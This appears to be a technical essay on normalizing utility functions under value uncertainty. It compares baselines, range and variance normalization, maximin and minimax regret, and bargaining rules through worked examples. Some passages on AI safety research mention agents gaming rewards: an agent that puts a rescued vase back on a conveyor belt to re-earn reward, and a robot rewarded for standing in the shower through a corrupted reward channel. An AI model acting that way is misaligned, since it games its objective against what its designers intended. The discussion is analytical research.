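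The apprentice could improve on the experts because Syed and Schapire had told it which features were good. If we aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad, they advise including both the feature and its negative. But if we do this for every feature, any departure from the expert's totals is a loss under some weights, so the apprentice can only imitate. How far an agent can improve on a baseline therefore depends on how much its hypotheses agree.

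Their method also works without an expert if μ_E is set to 0. How the features are coded then determines the zero point. In the simulator, the collision feature was 0 during contact and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature had the same two values, and the three speeds scored ½, ¾ and 1. If a car never crashes or leaves the road, the lowest of its three feature averages is ½. Any collision reduces that minimum, so the apprentice drove at medium speed and avoided collisions.

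Suppose we add ½ to the collision and off-road features. The careful car's lowest score is now its ¾ for speed. A fast car that stays on the road but touches other cars a fifth of the time has a lowest score of 0.9, so it ranks higher under maximin. If we measured scores relative to an expert's, the added ½ would cancel.

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) compared versions of their method with and without an expert baseline. They considered full maximin too conservative, so they used the average of the worst few per cent of cases, which they could blend with the expected return. One version applies this measure to a policy's return, and the other to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. The two versions lead to the same choice of policy when the agent considers only the expected return.

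In a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs, the demonstrator had crossed only white cells. Starting from a part of the grid with no demonstrations, the most cautious policy without the baseline took a shortcut through a red cell, while the most cautious policy with the baseline avoided red cells altogether.

A simplified case with two reward functions shows why. Suppose the demonstrator crossed six white cells. The agent can cross eight white cells or take a shortcut over three white cells and one red cell.

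| Costs | Long route | Shortcut | Demonstrator | Long route minus demonstrator | Shortcut minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 10, red 12 | −80 | −42 | −60 | −20 | 18 |
| White 1, red 50 | −8 | −53 | −6 | −2 | −47 |
| **Lowest** | −80 | **−53** | | **−20** | −47 |

Without a baseline, the worst case for the long route is that every cell carries a large penalty, so the agent chooses a short one. But large penalties on white cells would have lowered the demonstrator's return too, so subtracting that return removes most of the loss. The remaining risk comes from entering cells the demonstrator never visited. Brown and colleagues didn't assume that any one reward function was correct, so their experiment shows how the policies differ but not which zero point is better.

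An expert baseline also requires a good estimate of what the expert does. Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, point out that teachers often demonstrate the hardest situations, which distorts estimates of how often the expert would reach each state. Some methods that rely on these estimates can fail even if the expert has shown the right action in every state. Doko and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret relative to any policy consistent with the demonstrations. With no demonstrations, every policy is consistent and the rule is ordinary minimax regret. As demonstrations accumulate, the set of consistent policies shrinks towards the expert's own policy, so the zero point moves from the best option's value towards the expert's.

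### What counts as doing nothing

Inaction can mean several things in a changing world, even though it looks like the most neutral baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines these meanings for agents that are penalized for changing their surroundings. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. Measuring departures from what would have happened without the agent removes this incentive.

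An agent using maximin can interfere in the same way. Suppose that, compared with the starting state, letting the customer eat is worth −10 under one hypothesis and 5 under another, while removing the dish is worth 0 under both. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent removes the dish because the worst case is then 0 instead of −10. With inaction as the baseline, letting the customer eat is worth 0 under both hypotheses and removing the dish is worth 10 and −5, so the agent leaves the dish alone.

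Inaction can mean never having acted or doing nothing from now on. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, where it would have broken. If the baseline is never having acted, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Updating the baseline at every step prevents this. With maximin, however, an updated baseline can lock in earlier choices. An agent that moves from N to D and then treats D as the status quo never leaves D, although with different units it would have moved from N to C or B.

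Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. They consider designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. With inaction as the zero point, maximin would still avoid the crash, since almost any manoeuvre is better under every hypothesis. But a guarantee of doing no worse than a crash is of little use, and the choice between manoeuvres would depend on the units chosen for the utility functions.

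### Status-quo bias or a safe default

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, showed in experiments that people stick disproportionately with doing nothing or with their previous decision. They found the same tendency in university staff's choices of health and retirement plans. Using the status quo as the zero point builds this tendency into maximin. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that a planner who maximizes the worst-case improvement over current practice keeps that practice whenever the range of possible effects of changing it includes zero. In Manski's example of two medical treatments, switching from the first to the second could change the survival rate by anything from −20 to 50 percentage points, so the planner keeps whichever treatment is already in use.

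Milnor's theorem helps locate the bias. With a fixed baseline, maximin over gains is unaffected by separate shifts, never picks an option that another beats under every hypothesis, and never changes its ranking of two options when a third is added. It must therefore violate the theorem's remaining condition, symmetry. Since it treats the hypotheses alike, the violation must come from singling out one option as the baseline.

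This isn't necessarily irrational. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) develops a theory in which the status quo can matter and which includes standard choice theory as a special case. A baseline also offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the units, because rescaling a utility function can't turn a loss relative to the baseline into a gain. This is useful to an agent that has no common unit and may have to answer to people who hold any of the hypotheses.

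Work on uncertainty about facts provides a further argument. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) train a policy on recorded data and prove, under certain assumptions, that it is no worse than the policy that produced the data, however they set the parameter that controls its pessimism. In one task, the trained policy did better than the original over a thousandfold range of settings, while a method that maximizes a pessimistic estimate of the return, with no baseline, did so only in a narrow range. They argue that in healthcare, introducing a new treatment policy is ethical only when we are confident that it is no worse than the existing one.

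An agent can follow the default in some states and depart from it in others. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe a method that follows the baseline policy in states where its model of the environment is inaccurate and improves on it elsewhere. An agent with several value hypotheses could likewise keep the default where the hypotheses conflict and change its behaviour where they agree.

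This kind of caution can still make an agent miss large benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would pass by a giant pot of gold. Missing such benefits is easier to accept if the default is known to be tolerable under every hypothesis, as a long-used treatment may be. The drawback is most serious when one hypothesis implies that current practice is a disaster. For example, an agent that sets the present at zero will keep factory farming as long as one of its hypotheses implies that every alternative is a loss, however small.

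## Setting the unit by the range from worst to best

A baseline sets only the zero point. When N was the baseline, the choice among B, C and D still depended on how the units of U1 and U2 compared. *Range normalization* sets the zero points and the units together, by giving the worst option under each hypothesis the value 0 and the best option the value 1:

Vᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ).

Here mᵢ and Mᵢ are the lowest and highest values that any option has under hypothesis i. The formula has the same form as the earlier conversion with two reference outcomes, H and G, and removes the original zero point and unit for the same reason. But in that conversion, the agent had grounds to think that H had the same value under every hypothesis, and that G did too. With range normalization, the agent simply treats the best options under different hypotheses as equally good, and the worst options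 as equally bad, although the best option usually differs between hypotheses, as does the worst.

In the five-option example, we divide U1 by 100 and U2 by 10.

| Option | V1 | V2 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| C | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both select B. They must agree because every function peaks at 1. An agent that normalizes by the range doesn't have to choose between the two rules as long as the best option under each hypothesis is available.

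### The zero-one rule and Lockhart's principle

Economists call range normalization the zero-one rule and use it to compare different people's utilities. Dhillon and Mertens's relative utilitarianism, for example, scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this is the only possible way to compare people's utilities if utility represents only the strength of a person's preferences.

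Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule for moral theories in 2000, calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In a given situation, the principle treats each competing theory's best possible action as equally right, and does the same for each theory's worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes the principle in full.

The formula would divide by zero for a theory that ranks all the actions equally, so Lockhart counts every action as maximally right under such a theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead leave the theory's function unchanged. This doesn't affect a ranking by expected value, because the theory adds the same amount to every option. But it could affect a ranking by maximin. If the constant were 0, no option could have a lowest value above 0, and B would tie with A. Lockhart's convention avoids this, because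 a value of 1 never lowers an option's minimum.

Two critics thought the rule was arbitrary. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that one could just as fairly give the worst option the value 0 and make the values of all the options add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalize the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the maximum and the mean. Both alternatives change the result in the example. Under Sen's, we divide U1 by 245 and U2 by 29, and maximin selects C over B because C's lowest value is 0.18 and B's is 0.17. Under Sepielli's, the distance from the mean to the maximum is 51 for U1 and 4.2 for U2, and both maximin and minimax regret select C.

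Range normalization has a more principled description. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from a constant function, which would have no influence. If the distance between two functions is their largest difference on any option, the nearest constant is halfway between the best and worst values, and the distance to it is half the range. (For U1, the nearest constant is 50 and the distance is 50.) Range normalization therefore puts every hypothesis at the same distance from indifference. But other definitions of distance lead to other units, and this one ignores every option between the best and the worst. It also makes the scale sensitive to options that nobody would choose, as Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024).

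### Sprumont's axioms for the worst case

Relative utilitarianism does not favor compromise. Suppose two people have opposite preferences between options a and b. Their 0–1 utilities for any lottery between a and b add up to 1, so the theory ranks tossing a coin no higher than choosing b. Peter Diamond and Sen had made a similar criticism of classical utilitarianism, arguing that a lottery is better because it gives both people a chance.

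In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) responds with a worst-case rule that ranks options by leximin on 0–1 utilities. Leximin is a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest values. For example, it ranks (0.5, 0.7) above (0.5, 0.5), whereas maximin treats them as equally good.

Sprumont starts with people's preferences among lotteries and no information about how their utilities compare. Five axioms then single out leximin on the 0–1 scale:

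- **Pareto principle.** If nobody finds a worse than b, then a ranks at least as high as b, and strictly higher if somebody finds it better.
- **Anonymity.** Exchanging the preferences of different people doesn't change the ranking.
- **Preference for compromise.** Suppose some people prefer a to b and all the others prefer b to a. If everyone finds c better than whichever of the two they like less, and no better than the other, then c ranks at least as high as the lower-ranked of a and b.
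- **Independence of inessential expansions.** New options don't change the ranking of the old ones if nobody finds any of them better than their previous best or worse than their previous worst.
- **Separability.** The ranking of two options doesn't depend on the preferences of people who are indifferent between them.

The first four alone imply that an option always ranks higher if its lowest 0–1 utility is higher. Separability matters only for breaking ties when there are three or more people.

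These axioms justify range normalization only to the extent that independence of inessential expansions is justified, because that axiom fixes the scale. Sprumont describes another scale that satisfies the other four axioms. It defines a person's utility for an option as the proportion of all available lotteries that they don't prefer to it. He sees no compelling ethical reason for the independence axiom and defends it mainly as a practical convenience, since with it the ranking changes only when someone's best or worst option changes.

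Preference for compromise is also a very demanding axiom. Suppose we add to the five-option example an option with 0–1 values of 0.01 under both hypotheses. This option counts as a compromise between A, with values of 1 and 0, and E, with values of 0 and 1. The axiom therefore requires it to rank at least as high as one of them, and leximin ranks it above both.

The argument about giving everyone a chance doesn't apply to value hypotheses, since ignoring a hypothesis doesn't wrong it. An agent could still accept preference for compromise as insurance, if it cares more about getting a little value for certain than about getting a lot under only one hypothesis.

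### Kalai–Smorodinsky: shares of the best possible gain

Bargaining theory has a similar rule with a different zero point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, prove that exactly one solution to two-person bargaining satisfies four axioms. It assigns 0 to the status quo, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree, and 1 to the best outcome each could hope for. It then gives both people the same share of their best possible gain, and makes that share as large as possible. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends the solution to any number of people by using leximin.

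Sprumont identifies monotonicity as the key to Kalai and Smorodinsky's result. Monotonicity requires that if more outcomes become feasible but nobody's lowest or highest utility changes, nobody ends up with less utility.

To apply the objective to the example, suppose again that the status quo is N instead of C. N is worth 20 under U1 and 3 under U2, so the best possible gain is 80 under U1 and 7 under U2.

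| Option | Share of the best gain, U1 | Share of the best gain, U2 | Lowest share | Lowest value on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.5** |
| C | 0.31 | 0.43 | **0.31** | 0.45 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| E | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The smallest share is largest for C, at 0.31. With the full range from worst to best, the agent still picks B, since N isn't the best or worst option under either hypothesis. The status quo changes the unit as well as the zero point, so one U2 point now counts as 80/7, or about 11.4, U1 points, instead of the 10 it is worth with the full range. Minimax regret switches from B to C when a U2 point is worth 11 U1 points, so it also selects C in the new units.

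Bargaining theorists usually exclude outcomes that are worse than the status quo for somebody. Doing so here would remove A and E and reduce the best gains to 50 and 5. C would still win, with a lowest share of 0.5 compared with 0.4 for B.

### Nakamura's relative maximin rule

Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, studies what he calls the relative maximin rule, which maximizes the smallest share. It differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in how it handles ties. Suppose the best available shares are 0.6 for one person and 0.9 for the other, and either person can give up utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal shares, so it selects 0.6 for both and wastes the second person's extra 0.3. Relative maximin selects every outcome in which the smallest share is 0.6, including the one where the second person keeps 0.9. The two rules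 select the same outcomes if the attainable utilities form a convex set, as they do when people can agree on any lottery.

Nakamura proves that relative maximin is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. In words, they are:

- No available outcome is better for everyone than a chosen one, and for at least one chosen outcome, nobody could gain without someone else losing.
- If we multiply one person's attainable utilities by a positive number, that person's utility in the chosen outcomes is multiplied by the same number.
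- If exchanging people leaves the set of attainable utilities unchanged, then exchanging them in a chosen outcome gives another chosen outcome.
- Suppose everyone's best attainable utility is the same, and remains so after we remove some outcomes. If any of the chosen outcomes are left, exactly those are chosen from the smaller set.
- Small changes in what is attainable don't cause sudden jumps in the choice.
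- Suppose again that everyone's best attainable utility is the same, and that two outcomes differ only for two people. If the outcome with the wider gap is chosen, so is the one that raises the worse-off person and lowers the better-off person without reversing their order.

The second axiom rules out comparing the original units. In bargaining theory, it usually expresses the view that such comparisons are meaningless. Nakamura assumes that utilities are comparable, but defends the axiom as a principle of responsibility. On this principle, someone who has worked to become more productive and can now achieve twice as much utility deserves twice as much. This defense doesn't extend to hypotheses, because their high values aren't the result of effort. An agent that applies the rule to hypotheses therefore needs the bargaining theorists' justification, that comparing the original units is meaningless.

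Nakamura also suggests a partial normalization as a topic for future research. It divides each person's gains by the pth power of their best gain, where p is between 0 and 1. Setting p = 0 keeps the original units, and setting p = 1 gives relative maximin. With N as the status quo, the example's maximin choice changes from D to C at about p = 0.5. A partial normalization would suit an agent with some confidence in its original units, but only if it had a way to choose p.

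### Proportional regret and the one-half bound

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, applies range normalization to regret. If M and m are the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can achieve under a reward function R, and a policy's own return is J, its *proportional regret* is

p = (M − J) / (M − m).

After range normalization, regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and potential shaping and rescaling don't affect it. The STARC bounds apply to this normalized regret because they bound regret as a share of the range.

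Turner proves that no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below one half if the set of hypotheses includes both a reward function and its negation. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the policy's return into −J. The best possible return becomes −m and the worst becomes −M, so the policy's proportional regret under −R is

(−m + J) / (−m + M) = (J − m) / (M − m) = 1 − p.

Either p or 1 − p is at least one half. Because shifts and positive rescalings make no difference, the bound also holds if the second function is −aR + b for any positive a.

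For example, the theorem applies to the robot that can stay at its base or go to a work site. Under R1, the return is 2 for staying and 8 for going, and under R2 it is 6 for staying and 4 for going, so multiplying the R1 returns by −1/3 and adding 20/3 gives the R2 returns. Staying has a proportional regret of 1 under R1, and going has a proportional regret of 1 under R2. If the robot can randomize, it minimizes its maximum proportional regret by tossing a fair coin, which has a proportional regret of one half under both R1 and R2.

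In the original units, the robot would minimize its maximum regret by going to the site with probability 3/4, because the regret from a wrong choice is three times as large under R1. If we divided R2's rewards by 100, this probability would rise to 0.997, but the coin toss would still minimize the largest proportional regret. Range normalization gives an opposing hypothesis equal weight however small its range is in the original units.

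U1 and U2 rank the five options in opposite orders, but they aren't exact negations, so the bound doesn't apply to them. B's largest proportional regret is exactly one half. If the agent could randomize, choosing B with probability 5/7 and D with probability 2/7 would reduce this to 0.41.

### Why very broad sets of hypotheses give little guidance

An agent that knows almost nothing about the correct reward function might include in its set every function whose rewards lie between two limits. This set contains a reversed version of each function. Turner shows that the bound then holds in any environment where the agent's choices make a difference.

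When every function has a reversed partner, minimax regret favours the policy that stays closest to the middle of the range under every hypothesis, since the larger of p and 1 − p is ½ + |p − ½|. Doing very well under one function counts against a policy as much as doing very badly, because it means doing very badly under the reversed function.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already proved a similar result for agents whose observed reward may be wrong. In one example, a household robot observes a high reward for standing in the shower. Standing there is a mistake if that reward is false, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the false one.

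The proof pairs each true reward function, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with the function that gives 1 minus each reward. If rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, both functions can produce the same observations, so the robot behaves the same way in either case. Over t steps, its true rewards under the two functions add up to t. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. All these regrets are in the same unit because the theorem assumes that every reward function uses the same 0–1 scale, an assumption that Turner's version doesn't need.

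In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) apply the earlier bound to learning a person's values from their behaviour. If we assume nothing about how rational the person is, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, since the person might be pursuing it badly. So even an agent that has observed everything the person does can't rule out a regret of half the maximum.

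Turner shows that regret can be kept lower if someone can correct the agent later. Suppose the agent acts for t steps in a way that always lets it return to its starting state within k more steps, and then switches to the best policy for the correct reward function. Its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever that function is. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, t is ten and k is five, the regret is at most 14 per cent of the range.

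The robot can benefit in the same way, although its discount factor of 1/2 halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. If it stays at its base for one step and then learns that R1 is correct, its return is 1 + ½ × 8 = 5, a proportional regret of one half. If it learns that R2 is correct, it stays and has no regret. But if it goes to the site at once, it can't return, so learning later that R2 is correct doesn't help.

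### Do two-level theories get too much say?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject range normalization because of how it treats theories that sort nearly all options into two groups. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She is 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

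Suppose we take the range over all possible options, not just those Sophie has now. Under the absolutist theory, lying is then worse than not lying by the whole range. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, the utilitarian range is 20 billion, so saving a family of four is worth one five-billionth of it. Maximizing expected value rules out the lie unless Sophie's confidence in absolutism is below about one in five billion. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find such a result incredible.

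They present this as an objection to maximizing expected value with range-normalized theories. Maximin and minimax regret ignore Sophie's confidence, so the small amount of confidence that absolutism needs can't be what makes the result absurd under those rules. An agent that objects to giving an improbable hypothesis full weight has to remove it from the list or use another rule.

Both rules forbid the lie. Under the absolutist theory, lying has a value of 0 and a regret of 1, while not lying has a value of 1. Under utilitarianism, not lying has a value of about 0.5 if the world is about halfway between the utilitarian extremes, and its regret is one five-billionth.

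Lockhart's own version gives a different result because it considers only the actions available in the situation. With two actions, each theory assigns 1 to the action it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the actions tie under maximin and minimax regret. Maximizing expected value means following the theory Sophie finds more probable, so she may lie.

To test whether the scaling itself gives two-level theories too much influence, we can add a third hypothesis, U3, to the five-option example. U3 forbids B and D and permits A, C and E. We give forbidden options the value 0 and permitted ones the value s, which range normalization sets to 1.

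| Value of permitted options under U3 | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (range normalization) | C (lowest value 0.45) | C (largest regret 0.55) |
| s = 0.5 | C (lowest value 0.45) | B (largest regret 0.5) |
| s = 0.01 | C (lowest value 0.01) | B (largest regret 0.5) |

The objection also applies to minimax regret. Breaking the prohibition produces a regret of s, so the agent respects it if s is above 0.55 and breaks it if s is below that. Range normalization sets s at 1 however serious the prohibition is. Someone who thinks this gives U3 too much weight can reduce its unit, as variance normalization would do relative to theories with a few extreme options.

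Reducing the unit doesn't help under maximin. Every forbidden option has a lowest value of 0, and C has a positive lowest value however small s is. The two-level theory therefore has a veto whenever some permitted option is above the worst under every other hypothesis. The veto comes from putting the worst option at 0, so removing it requires a different zero point. When s is 1, U3 has no influence beyond its veto, because it gives every permitted option the highest possible value and the other hypotheses determine which of them has the highest minimum. If two such theories between them forbid every option, all the lowest values are 0 and maximin can't choose.

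Whether a two-level theory's influence is excessive depends on what the normalization is for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want theories with equal probability to have equal say. They mention the reply that one can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that if little is at stake under a theory, we should represent it that way. This reply counts against any method that equalizes stakes, including range normalization, but only if the agent has another way to compare the stakes.

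### Unbounded utilities

Range normalization requires a best and a worst value. Total utilitarianism has neither if there is no limit to the number of happy or miserable people there could be. Sprumont avoids this problem by using lotteries over a finite list of options, and Nakamura by assuming that the attainable utilities form a closed and bounded set. In reinforcement learning, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep returns bounded.

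If an unbounded hypothesis is given artificial bounds, even very wide ones, the maximin choice depends on where those bounds are. Suppose the range of U1 covers possible outcomes beyond the five available options, while the range of U2 remains 0 to 10.

| Range assumed for U1 | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | B (lowest value 0.07) | E (largest regret 0.1) |
| −900 to 100 | E (lowest value 0.9) | E (largest regret 0.1) |
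| −1,000 to 1,000 | C (lowest value 0.52) | E (largest regret 0.05) |

Raising the upper bound moves the U1 values of the five options towards 0. These become the lowest values, so maximin ranks the options by U1, except that it rejects A because A's U2 value is 0. Lowering the lower bound moves the U1 values towards 1, so maximin ranks the options by U2 and selects E. If both bounds are equally far from 0, the U1 values are all close to one half, and maximin selects C.

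Minimax regret depends only on the distance between the bounds. As that distance grows, every regret under U1 shrinks towards 0, and U1 loses its influence over the choice. The wider the range of outcomes possible under a hypothesis, the less minimax regret protects the agent if that hypothesis is correct.

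## Setting the unit by variance or another measure of spread

Range normalization uses only the best and worst options under each hypothesis, while *variance normalization* uses all of them. It scales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance over a stated distribution of options. The variance is the average squared distance of a function's values from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, becomes the unit. If the five options in the example have equal weight, the standard deviation is 34.1 for U1 and 3.37 for U2, so one U2 point counts as 10.1 U1 points.

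Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend variance normalization as the best way to give theories "equal say", meaning that two theories in which an agent has equal confidence should have equal influence over its decisions. Scaling total and average utilitarianism to match at a tiny population would violate this, because total utilitarianism would then determine almost every real decision about population size, even for an agent that finds it improbable.

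They distinguish three things a normalization might do. It might describe how theories really compare, replace the real comparison so that high-stakes theories don't dominate, or provide a scale where no real comparison exists. They think equal say matters for the last two, but disagree among themselves about the first.

### Influence as distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from a constant one, which represents indifference between all options. They give each theory the same influence, so the scale depends on how we measure distance. If distance is the largest difference on any option, this gives range normalization.

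Ordinary straight-line distance, called Euclidean distance, leads to variance. With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Its distance from the function that gives every option the value c is

√Σ(U(x) − c)².

The distance from U to a constant c is smallest when c is the mean of U, and it then equals √n times the standard deviation. Since n is the same for every hypothesis, equal distances mean equal standard deviations. In the example, the nearest constants are 49 for U1 and 5.8 for U2, at distances of 76.3 and 7.5.

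If we add up the absolute differences instead, the nearest constant is the median, and equal distances mean that the values have the same average distance from their median. There are infinitely many other measures of distance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that the Euclidean measure isn't obviously correct, though it is the only one in this family that treats all directions in the space alike.

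### Influence as voting power

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Let S be the expected value function of an agent whose confidence in the various theories could be anything. We move a tiny share p of that confidence to a theory T, so the agent now maximizes (1 − p)S + pT.

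Suppose T prefers A to B. The change makes the agent switch from B to A only if S ranked B above A by less than

p/(1 − p) × (T(A) − T(B)).

When p is tiny, the chance of this is proportional to T(A) − T(B). Across all pairs of options, T's chance of changing the decision is proportional to the average absolute difference between the values T assigns to two randomly chosen options. Giving every theory the same chance therefore leads to *mean absolute difference normalization*.

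But some switches are worth more than others according to T. To get the expected gain, we multiply the chance of each switch by its value to T, which is again T(A) − T(B). The result is proportional to the average squared difference between two random options, which is twice the variance. Variance normalization therefore gives every theory the same expected gain from a small increase in the agent's confidence in it. The proof assumes that the agent's initial uncertainty treats the options symmetrically and that the presence of one option gives no information about which others are available. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this version of the argument more natural, and they tentatively conclude that variance normalization is best because it is the only method that both arguments support.

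Both arguments concern an agent that maximizes expected value. Minimax regret depends on each hypothesis's largest regrets, which can differ even when the variances are equal. Suppose that, of 100 options, one hypothesis gives a single option the value 1 and the rest 0, while another gives half of them 1 and half 0. After both are scaled to variance 1, missing the single good option has a regret of about 10 under the first hypothesis, and choosing from the bad half has a regret of 2 under the second. If the first hypothesis's good option is in the second's bad half, minimax regret selects it.

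Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord objected that range normalization favours theories that put nearly all options into two groups. Variance normalization reduces the influence of those theories, but under minimax regret it can give too much influence to a hypothesis with a few exceptional options. Range normalization gives every hypothesis the same largest possible regret, which is arguably a better way to give hypotheses equal say under minimax regret.

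### A unit without a zero point

Variance normalization doesn't fix the zero point of each utility function. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave each function's mean free because the ranking by expected value doesn't depend on it. They mention that it may be convenient to set the means to 0, which turns the values into what statisticians call z-scores. Under maximin, the choice of means can change the ranking of options.

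| Option | U1 z-score | U2 z-score | Lowest z-score | Largest regret, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.49 | −1.72 | −1.72 | 2.97 |
| B | 0.62 | −0.24 | −0.24 | **1.48** |
| C (status quo) | −0.12 | 0.06 | **−0.12** | 1.61 |
| D | −0.56 | 0.65 | −0.56 | 2.05 |
| E | −1.44 | 1.25 | −1.44 | 2.93 |

Maximin selects C when the mean utility under each hypothesis is set to zero. It selects B when the best option under each hypothesis is set to zero, which makes it equivalent to minimax regret, and also when the worst option is set to zero. An agent that applies maximin to z-scores treats an average option as equally good under every hypothesis, and neither argument for equal say supports this assumption.

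### Other measures of spread

*Max-mean normalization* equalizes the distance from the mean to the best option, which Sepielli suggested when criticizing Lockhart's rule. *Mean-min normalization* equalizes the distance from the worst option to the mean, and is equivalent to Sen's proposal when every function covers the same number of options. The table shows the results of applying these and the other measures to the example.

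| Measure set equal | U1 | U2 | U1 points per U2 point | Maximin, worst at zero | Maximin, mean at zero | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 10 | 10.0 | B | C | B |
| Standard deviation | 34.1 | 3.37 | 10.1 | B | C | B |
| Mean absolute difference | 38.4 | 3.68 | 10.4 | B | C | B |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 28 | 2.6 | 10.8 | B | C | B |
| Max-mean | 51 | 4.2 | 12.1 | B | C | C |
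| Mean-min | 49 | 5.8 | 8.4 | C | C | B |

The first four measures give almost the same unit here because U1 and U2 spread their values in similar ways, so the zero point matters more than the measure of spread. The units differ more in the case with 100 options, where the regret from missing the single good option is about 10 times the standard deviation, 50 times the mean absolute difference, and 100 times the mean absolute deviation from the median. For the evenly split hypothesis, the largest regret is 2 in all three units.

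Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject max-mean and mean-min normalization because each can scale a theory and its reverse differently. Suppose a theory gives 99 options the value 1 and one option the value 0. Its mean is 0.01 below its maximum, so max-mean multiplies its values by 100. If we reverse the theory's preferences, so that 99 options have the value 0 and one has the value 1, max-mean multiplies the values by only about 1.01. Mean-min multiplies the original theory's values by about 1.01 and the reversed theory's by 100.

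### Duplicated options and the need for a distribution

Unlike the range, which depends only on which options are in the set, the other measures also depend on how much weight each option has. If all options have equal weight, adding exact copies of one can change which option maximin selects, even though the agent can do nothing new. If we add two copies of E to the example, making seven options, the mean falls to 35 for U1 and rises to 7 for U2. With these means set to zero, maximin selects D, whose lowest z-score is −0.14, over C, whose lowest is now −0.29. If we add two copies of A instead, maximin selects B.

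Minimax regret is less sensitive to copies because they change only the units. It selects B until there are 19 extra copies of E, then switches to C.

Letting copies share the weight of one option would solve this problem, but the agent would have to recognize the copies, and many options are only nearly identical. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose weighting options by the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence. If it used its current probabilities instead, the scale would change as it learned, and it might choose an option knowing it would later wish it had chosen another.

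### Armstrong's comparison

Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and compared five of them in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He treats the agent's options as policies, each specifying what the agent will do in every situation.

| Method | Same unit for a function and its negation | Unaffected by duplicated options | Unaffected by irrelevant information |
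|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

The last column concerns information that is irrelevant under every hypothesis, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected. Suppose an agent will face one of two decisions, each with probability one half. The first decision matters only under hypothesis X and the second only under hypothesis Y, and in each case the options are worth 0 and 1. The standard deviation over all policies is 0.25 under both hypotheses.

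Now suppose that before making the second decision, the agent will learn which of two equally likely colours the star is. It can plan a different choice for each colour, so it has more policies. Under Y, many of the new policies have middling values because they make the right choice for one colour and the wrong choice for the other. The range under Y is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.18, so variance normalization gives Y about 1.4 times as much weight as before. Armstrong considers this a serious problem for variance normalization, because it means we can't ignore irrelevant facts when setting the scale.

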